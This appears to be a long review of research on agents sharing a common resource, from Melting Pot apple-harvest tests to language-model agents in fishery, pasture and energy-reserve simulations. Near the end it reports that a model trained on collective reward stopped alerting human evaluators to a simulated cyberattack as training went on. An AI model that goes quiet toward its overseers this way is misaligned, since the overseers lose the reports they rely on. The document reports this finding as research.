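On the partnership map, prosocial agents scored lower when more of the strangers they met were trustworthy, while zappers did not lower their scores. This is probably because the trustworthy partners guarded too well and, once they held a room, shut out any agent that arrived late. An exploiter trained against twelve zappers collected 224 apples, so the zappers left plenty for others. A focal agent's score depends heavily on how much the strangers leave behind, so scores are useful for comparing different agents in one scenario, but not one agent across scenarios.

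The 2021 version also included a test with no strangers, in which copies of a single agent fill every position. Prosocial V-MPO agents scored 65.9 on the open map, the same as in training, but 12.6 on the partnership map, compared with 45.3 in training. They had probably come to rely on different agents playing different roles on the partnership map. Agents that have learned a rule everyone can follow at once should score as well in this test as in training, but so would agents that share a habit.

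The rescaled scores can mislead here because the exploiters sometimes did poorly themselves. On the open map, they collected only about 16 apples because they too were selfish and stripped the patches, so an agent with a rescaled score near theirs would have failed in the usual way. Agapiou and colleagues also list one closed-map scenario in which the exploiter did no better than a random agent.

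### What the protocol leaves out

Melting Pot assumes that agents already know their physical surroundings, so apples regrow in the test exactly as they did in training. This deliberate choice isolates the effect of new partners, but the benchmark therefore hardly tests changes in scarcity or regrowth. It also can't test transfer to a different game. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent trained in one game may be unable to act in another at all, because the observations and available actions may differ.

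The other limitation is that the score does not depend on how the focal agents share the harvest. Five agents with 20 apples each score the same as one with 100 and four with none. On the closed map, where two agents start in rooms and others start outside, the score could hide much inequality.

The score also does not measure how the unfamiliar partners fare. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning the river and do not react to free riders. The focal agents' best response is to eat apples and never clean. This is sensible when the bots already clean enough, but an agent that free rides no matter how much others clean gets the same high score.

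Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' average return and how equally it is distributed among them. In tests where focal agents were not in the majority, strangers generally earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones, and their earnings were usually distributed at least as equally. These measures are optional additions to the benchmark and do not cover inequality among the focal agents.

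### The Melting Pot contest

Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on Melting Pot. The final round had 51 hidden scenarios, and the winner used hand-written behaviour tailored to each game. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the abilities behind the entries' scores.

The contest organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as following a convention or returning a favour. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these demands. They estimated a basic success rate $\rho$ for each entry, which applies where a demand is absent, and an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$. If $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when scenario $i$ makes demand $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is

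$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right]$$

Suppose two invented entries differ in $\rho$ and in their ability to follow conventions. The first has $\rho = 0.95$ and an ability of 0.6, and the second has $\rho = 0.98$ and an ability of 0.5. In a scenario that requires only convention-following, both score about 0.44. In a scenario with no social demands, the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.87. The second entry would win a contest with both kinds of scenario, even though it is worse at following conventions.

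Similarly, higher-scoring entries in the contest tended to have higher basic success rates, but some low-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours than some high-scoring ones. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation did not matter.

The analysis provides little evidence about norms because the contest applied the labels "sanctioning" and "teaching" to exactly the same scenarios. No analysis of the scores could separate the two, so they were treated as one ability, and the entries did not differ much in it. The analysis also pooled all the games, so the results do not show how well any entry managed a commons.

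### Later tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers still use Melting Pot's hidden bots. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested an agent that predicts its partner's intentions. The agent did better than the other methods with three unfamiliar bots in a two-player mining game. Mining gold takes both players and gives each of them 8 points, while either can mine iron alone for 1 point. The main difficulty is finding a willing partner, not preserving a shared stock.

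A contest for agents built on language models followed the Melting Pot contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some of its agents did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across different settings and partners.

A cleaner design varies partners and surroundings separately, then together. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) did this in a cooperative foraging game by moving the goals, replacing the partner, or doing both. The study compared four ways of training:

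- Agents that trained with copies of themselves failed when the goals moved.
- Agents that trained with a varied set of partners failed in the same way.
- Agents that trained with copies of themselves in many different layouts coped well with new goal locations but did worse with a new partner.
- Agents that trained with a population of partners from the third group coped with both changes at once, and scored about twice as much as the third group when both changed.

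The third result is the most interesting for a commons. Agents that trained only with themselves formed conventions that strangers did not share, even when the surroundings kept changing. If the same holds for harvesting, training on many levels of scarcity might teach agents how apples regrow without preparing them for new neighbours. But agents in the foraging game don't have to give anything up, so it tests coordination rather than restraint. A commons version would vary the regrowth rate instead of the goal locations, and include strangers that overharvest as well as strangers that cooperate.

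### How a newcomer could learn existing rules

Melting Pot's visitor tests are supposed to show whether a newcomer can pick up local customs. One uses the berry game described earlier, in which berries of a given colour ripen faster the more of the field that colour covers. Four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that persistently plant green. The newcomers should stop planting red, since they are too few to turn the field red and would only slow the ripening.

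In the 2021 results, selfish agents trained with A3C earned 137.5 on this visit, compared with 63.8 among themselves, although a green berry gave them half the reward of a red one. The score does not show whether they understood the local convention or simply ate berries that the residents had planted. Prosocial agents earned 14.0 on the visit, compared with 60.4 among themselves.

A resident test in the 2022 version comes closer to testing enforcement. Fourteen focal agents share the field with two bots that plant red or green, and the focal agents are supposed to punish the bots for planting against the group's convention. The score still depends on the berries the focal agents eat, not on whom they punish.

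In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), newcomers learn norms more directly. The agents assume that the group shares a set of norms and that most members comply with it while pursuing their own aims. A newcomer then infers which norms best explain the compliance and violations it observes.

Here is an invented example. A newcomer thinks it equally likely that a group does or does not forbid eating the last apple in a patch. It expects agents to spare a last apple 90 per cent of the time if there is such a rule, and 40 per cent of the time if there isn't. After seeing three agents in a row spare one, it updates the odds in favour of the rule:

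$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.4}\right)^3 \approx 11.4$$

That is a probability of about 92 per cent, which falls to about 65 per cent if a fourth agent then eats a last apple. The newcomer can learn from a few observations what might take a trial-and-error learner thousands of episodes.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that newcomers could learn a group's norms, including norms for managing resources. Agents that began with different beliefs about the norms could also come to agree on them. If members keep complying, each newcomer sees more evidence for the same rule, which helps the rule survive as membership changes.

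The method assumes that the group has norms, so it can identify a rule but is poorly suited to testing whether one exists. If agents spared the last apple out of habit, a newcomer using this method would still infer a prohibition. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents partly avoid this mistake because they learn from punishments, but they may learn very little when everyone obeys. An agent could combine the two approaches by learning a rule from compliance and using punishments to check whether the group enforces it.

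### A manager trained in simulation and tested with people

The strongest evidence of transfer to people comes from a program that managed a commons rather than using it. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an allocation policy on simulated players and then had it divide a shared resource among human players.

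Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the manager gives each player some units from the pool. Players keep what they want and return the rest, and the returned units grow by 40 per cent. An empty pool never recovers. If the manager hands out a full pool, the players must return 143 units to refill it, which leaves them 57 to keep.

Koster and colleagues compared the learned policy with simple rules. If $R_t$ is the size of the pool and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what player $i$ returned in the previous round, that player receives

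$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

With $w = 1$, everyone gets an equal share whatever they returned, so a selfish player returns nothing. With $w = 0$, shares are proportional to past returns, which rewards returning units but permanently excludes a player who returns nothing even once.

Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games between people under rules with different values of $w$, then trained neural networks to imitate the players. Finally, they trained the manager by reinforcement learning on games with these networks, rewarding it for the total that players kept.

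In the first test, 640 new participants played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule. A game lasted up to 40 rounds, but the players did not know this.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned policy | 65% | just over 0.2 |

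The learned policy was hardly better than proportional shares at sustaining the pool, but players kept about 150 per cent more in total under it. Among the games that lasted, all four players were still active at the end in 55 per cent of those under the learned policy and in none of those under proportional shares. Inequality was low under equal shares largely because the pool collapsed and nobody earned much.

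The learned policy divided units more equally when the pool was large. When the pool was small, it favoured players who returned more. It also punished players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a fairly generous offer to bring them back. This resembles the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's cases more than the fixed, heavy fines in many simulations.

Koster and colleagues turned these findings into a rule they could explain to players, by letting $w$ depend on the pool:

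$$w = \left(\frac{R_t}{200}\right)^{22}$$

With 150 units in the pool, $w$ is only 0.002, so shares are almost purely proportional, but $w$ rises to 0.32 at 190 units and 1 at 200. In a second experiment, people earned about as much under this rule as under the learned policy, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained policy than under the simple rule, but again less equally. They still preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand.

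The results also persisted as people gained experience. In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, each ending at an unpredictable time after at least 25 rounds. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained policy and fell under proportional shares.

The simulated players closely predicted the outcomes with people, even for the simple rule, which was not in their training data. This shows transfer to new individuals and new allocation rules, but only within the same game, and the simulated players were trained to imitate people recruited through the same website. These results do not show that the policy would work in a fishery, where a manager may not know the size of the stock or who took what.

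The manager took nothing from the pool for itself, so it had no incentive to overuse it. The players could not talk, punish one another or change the rule, and the manager alone decided who lost units and for how long. The players learned to sustain a resource under an outside authority. Their behavior is not a norm by the definition used here, because the group did not enforce it.

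## Language-model agents sharing a resource

The people who played Koster and colleagues' resource game already had ideas about fairness, and agents that run on language models also start with habits. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To use it as an agent, a researcher describes a situation in words, asks for an action, and then describes the result.

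The apple harvesters in the earlier sections began by acting randomly and changed their behaviour over thousands of episodes. A language-model agent usually plays one short game, and its weights do not change during it. It can respond only to its instructions, its stored notes and the conversation so far. But its training text probably included fisheries, quotas and Hardin's pasture. Most experiments with these agents, including the Energy Society and Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, therefore test whether behaviour learned in training works well in a commons, and reveal little about whether agents can learn restraint from sharing one.

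### Apples described in words

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three language-model agents into Commons Harvest, the apple game from the Melting Pot benchmark. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program described nearby apples and players in sentences, and the agents chose broad actions such as going to a position or firing at another player, which removed that player for five steps. Their instructions explained how apples regrow and that a bare patch stays bare.

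Over ten games per condition, agents given no personality instructions collected the most apples, and agents told to be cooperative collected the fewest. The cooperative agents seldom fired, so they did little to stop overharvesting or reduce crowding at a tree. Personality hardly affected how often agents moved towards the last apple on a tree. On a map with a single tree, no group managed the apples well, though cooperative agents kept the tree alive slightly longer. The agents were given the regrowth rule but did not reliably act on it.

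In another test, Mosquera and colleagues told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at Pedro. They may have been reacting to the label rather than punishing Pedro for overharvesting. Repeating the test with a restrained agent labelled selfish would distinguish between these explanations.

### A month in GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies restraint without requiring agents to navigate a map, which is a separate skill. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a resource for up to 12 months. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to take. The simulation then reveals all five choices, and the agents discuss them freely. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 units, but if it falls below 5 units, it collapses permanently.

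The same arithmetic has three different stories:

- In the fishery, agents catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes.
- In the pasture, they decide how many sheep to graze on up to 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month.
- In the pollution story, they own factories, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 per cent of a river.

The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take without leaving a smaller stock next month. If $h(t)$ is the stock and $g$ is the growth factor, the threshold is

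$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

With 100 tonnes of fish and $g = 2$, the threshold is 50 tonnes, or 10 for each of the five agents. If each agent takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes are left, which double to 80, so the threshold falls to 40 tonnes, or 8 per agent. If everyone takes 12 again, the third month starts with 40 tonnes, and the next round of fishing empties the lake. By then each agent has caught 32 tonnes on average, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year by taking 10 a month.

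The mistake is easy to repair early. If each agent takes only 6 tonnes in the second month, 50 tonnes remain and the lake is full again a month later. A group that talks after its first harvest therefore has time to recover, as long as it left some fish.

### Which groups survived

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the three scenarios. Groups using eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never made the resource last a full year, and most of those eight models took everything in the first month. The table shows the other five models and, for comparison, one of the eight. An agent catches 20 units in total if the group takes everything at once, and can catch at most 120.

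| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

Groups did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because an agent in the fishery has only one quantity to think about, whereas in the pasture it has to relate the number of sheep to the amount of grass.

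Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. GPT-4-turbo reached the maximum catch of 120 tonnes per agent, and DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weights model, reached 119. GPT-4o also sustained the fish stock for the whole year but caught only 71 tonnes per agent, less than it could have caught sustainably.

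These models are now old, so their failures in 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do. A 2026 test used GPT-4.1 and three other models in GovSim, and another recent test used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in a different commons. The second test is more relevant to the question of progress because every group in it drained the resource once it became scarce. However, two of its three models are small versions, so stronger models might have done better.

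### Talk and arithmetic

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of runs. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. When they could talk, agents in most conversations agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Janssen and colleagues made a similar comparison with people, whose harvests improved when they could send messages.

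Another change made the agents consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, which philosophers call universalisation. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Survival time rose by four months on average, and each agent's catch rose by 29 units.

The added sentence raised a moral question, but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit for that month, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. Asking "what if everybody does that?" without the number would show how much the question alone contributes. In the reproduction, GPT-4o agents kept the lake alive without the sentence, but adding it raised their catch from 71 tonnes to 116, which suggests that the number matters.

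Separate tests of 150 problems each also suggest that arithmetic and foresight matter. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without a group to talk to, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival between models. But larger models tend to be better at many things, so the correlation does not show that this skill sustained the lakes.

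Curvo and colleagues tested a scenario with the same mathematics but a harmful resource. Agents share a house and must spend time removing trash before it makes the house unlivable. The table shows how many months groups survived on average.

| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the added sentence | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
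| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Poor arithmetic is probably not the whole problem, because the weaker models did not fail in the house. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. It seems at least as likely that these models tend to pick large amounts, which would make them overfish a lake but remove plenty of trash.

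The story also changed what the agents discussed. In the house, some proposed a rota for taking out the trash, but none proposed a rota in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues think this reflects how people share chores in the models' training text. Translating the fishery instructions into Japanese, by contrast, made little difference to survival.

### Strangers in the group

GovSim's standard groups consist of copies of one model, which makes agreement easy. Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong models with GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes in the first month, before the agents can talk. If one of the five agents takes 20 tonnes of fish and the others take 10 each, 40 of the lake's 100 tonnes remain and the stock recovers to 80. If three agents take 20 each, only 20 tonnes remain and the stock recovers to 40.

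Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one weaker GPT-4o-mini agent survived the year in every run. The DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit, the GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch, and the others fished less while the stock recovered. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived the year in one run in three, and with three or four, it never did.

Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, although groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the resource in every run. Like some of the agents in the Melting Pot tests, the GPT-4-turbo agents could sustain a resource together but could not protect it from an unfamiliar agent.

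Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern of fishing, then added a fifth that was instructed to maximise its own profit and had no information about the earlier months. Of these runs, 33 per cent lasted a year, compared with 53 per cent in ordinary groups. Equality fell from 94 to 72, probably in part because the newcomer had missed three months of fishing. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others objected.

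GovSim has no fines or expulsions, so agents can enforce a limit only by talking or by overfishing in return. In the ordinary games, excuses and punishment together made up about 1 per cent of what agents said. The agreements look more like conventions than norms, though an agent that responds to a rebuke may not need a heavier penalty.

### Relationships stated in words

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the fishery the same but varied the relationships between agents described in each agent's instructions. These relationships were positive or negative and concerned attitude (how favourably agents view each other), trust (how far they believe each other) or influence (how they respond to each other's proposals). Groups had three or five agents, and each condition was run five times.

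Groups of three generally managed the lake better when all their relationships were positive than when all were negative. The difference was clearly above zero in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models, and both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B.

Describing the agents' relationships as positive did not reliably raise scores compared with not describing them at all. GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way in groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B often scored higher, and the other two models sometimes scored higher and sometimes lower. Stating that all relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The regrowth rule was the same in every condition, so arithmetic alone cannot explain these differences.

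Shen and colleagues also arranged the stated relationships in groups of five agents as a chain, a star or a tree. For Llama-3.3-70B with positive influence, the gain over stating no relationships was 41 points in a chain, 27 in a star and 0.3 in a tree. All agents could still talk to one another and drew on the same lake, so the experiment does not test locality. Comparing groups of three and five does not isolate group size either, because on the standard lake each agent can take 16 tonnes in a group of three but only 10 in a group of five.

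Agreement is useful in a fishery only if the agreed limit is low enough. Shen and colleagues show that agreements can become more frequent but less accurate, using exam questions on which three models initially disagreed. Under negative influence, one team agreed on 34 per cent of the questions, and 67 per cent of those agreements were correct. Under positive influence, it agreed on 77 per cent, and 58 per cent of those agreements were correct.

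### Rich and poor fisheries

GovSim gives agents the exact rules for how fish multiply. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) withholds its formulas from agents, partly to keep models from simply reproducing a strategy from their training text. Agents choose how much effort to put into fishing and see what they catch. They consume a fixed amount each round and starve if their savings run out. They can also give up some of their own resources to punish others, and they see how some of the others are doing.

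At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes for one. This gives the agents a form of collective choice, one of Ostrom's principles that most simulations lack.

Gupta and colleagues compared a poor fishery (growth rate 0.2) with a rich one (0.6). Agents started with altruistic advice, selfish advice, or a mixture across the group. Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

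In the poor fishery, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer with altruistic advice. Smaller models collapsed early whatever the advice. In the rich fishery, smaller models often did better with selfish advice, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little to live on. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted around 30 rounds.

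The difference between the two settings depends on the model and its starting advice. Gupta and colleagues analysed each setting separately and did not directly test the difference between them. A run also ended as soon as one agent starved, so a short run may reflect too much restraint rather than too little.

Voting helped more than learning from successful neighbours. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that could only learn from others lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Selfish groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds. A selfish agent that copies whoever is doing best may copy an overfisher.

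These voted rules are closer to norms than GovSim's agreements because agents could punish anyone who broke them. But the comparison did not test language-model groups without punishment, so it cannot show whether the rules worked because agents enforced them or because every agent had read the same rule.

### A shared energy reserve

Scarcity has a much clearer effect in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of a model act as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each is short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, so the group is short by 11 kWh. They can draw on a shared reserve, add to it, or reduce their own use. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh. It regrows fastest when half full and does not regrow when empty.

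The agents cannot talk or see what the others take. They are told to keep their own electricity running and warned that heavy use of the reserve can hurt everyone later. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the regrowth rate and ran each condition ten times for 24 rounds. The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level, on a scale from 0 (never below that level) to 1 (always empty).

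| Group's shortage relative to peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

In the first two rows, the reserve would stay healthy even if households drew their 2.75 kWh every night regardless of its level, so these results are not evidence of restraint. Restraint matters only in the last two rows, and no model showed enough of it. In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran nearly dry in 29 of 30 runs.

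In that condition, peak regrowth was 9.17 kWh a round, so the group would have needed to save only about 1.8 kWh. That is less than 0.5 kWh per household, or about 5 per cent of a household's nightly use.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what self-interested households would do. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the households preserve the reserve at every level of scarcity tested, but with 0.90 they drain it about as badly as the language models did. This similarity doesn't establish that the models discount the future at that rate, since they may instead have misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to anticipate one another's requests.

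In the scarcest condition, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not improve the other two models' results. The agents had no way to agree on a limit, so the result fits GovSim's finding that discussion matters. Running the same reserve with a nightly conversation would test whether discussion helps.

### A model trained on collective reward

Unlike the models in these experiments, the model in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) was trained to work in a group. Up to nine copies of the 120-billion-parameter model worked together on tasks such as writing software, and reinforcement learning rewarded all of them for the team's result. Zarov and colleagues then took versions of the model from different points in training and tested them on social dilemmas, which the training had not included.

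One was a public goods game, in which players pay into a common fund. Like a commons, it has a free-rider problem, but a player who does nothing is defecting, whereas a fisher who does nothing leaves fish for others. The standard game also has no stock that carries over between rounds, so selfish play in one round does not make the fund less productive in the next. In a fishery, overfishing leaves a smaller stock for later rounds, even if everyone then cooperates.

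Without punishment, contributions rose and fell sharply over training.

| Training step | Average share of money contributed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 150 to 180 | 31–47% |
| 186 to 200 | 50–53% |

Every version started the game generously, but later versions did not stay generous. In 71 per cent of runs from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. People also tend to cooperate less as a known end approaches.

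When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent at every stage of training. The option to punish therefore mattered far more than how long the model had trained on collective reward. One likely reason is that teammates in training all received the same reward, so they never had to choose between their own gain and the group's.

The model also played a fishery game. At every stage, agents requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. But the agents were told the quota, so they did not have to work it out. They could also report others to an authority but never did, perhaps because there was so little overfishing to report.

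That silence may have another cause. In a separate test, other agents pressed the model to join a simulated cyberattack. The model always refused, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent at step 50 to zero by step 186. An agent that follows a norm but does not report violations does little to enforce it.

### Norm, recall or arithmetic

An agent that takes 10 tonnes a month may have calculated the limit, may be repeating advice about fisheries from its training text, or may be following a rule because the other agents would punish violations. All three explanations predict the same catch in an ordinary game, so researchers have to change the game to tell them apart.

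Changing the growth rate would help show whether agents are simply recalling an answer. If GovSim's fish stock grew by half each month instead of doubling, the group could sustainably take only 33 tonnes from a full lake, or 6 per agent in whole tonnes. Agents that had memorised the usual answer would still take 10 each. Similar changes would help test for recall in the other studies.

| Study | Change to the experiment | What it would test |
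|---|---|---|
| Mosquera and colleagues | Call a restrained agent selfish | Whether agents punish behaviour or a label |
| Curvo and colleagues | Ask fishers how much to leave, not how much to take | Whether weak models just pick large numbers |
| Shen and colleagues | Tell every group the sustainable limit | Whether relationships matter once the arithmetic is done |
| Gupta and colleagues | Keep the vote but remove punishment | Whether the voted rule depends on enforcement |
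| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | State how much each household can safely draw | Whether agents drain the reserve through miscalculation |
| Zarov and colleagues | Add an agent that overfishes | Whether the others report it |

Arithmetic is the best-supported explanation so far, since several weak models went from one or two months to a full year once they had the limit. It does not explain everything, because changing the story or the stated relationships also changed the outcome while the mathematics stayed the same.

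Recall is harder to rule out. Gupta and colleagues hid the formulas, but their agents still knew that they were fishing in a lake, where general advice about not overfishing would apply. Such advice can help, but an agent may apply a familiar limit to a resource that grows more slowly, or fail to recognise a commons that does not look like a fishery. The households with the energy reserve may have failed to recognise theirs.

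The evidence for norms is the weakest. Avalon-M1's contributions depended heavily on whether punishment was possible, but its game had no resource to harvest. GovSim had a resource but no sanctions. Gupta and colleagues' fishery had both, but nobody measured whether agents who broke the rule were more likely to be punished than agents who kept it.
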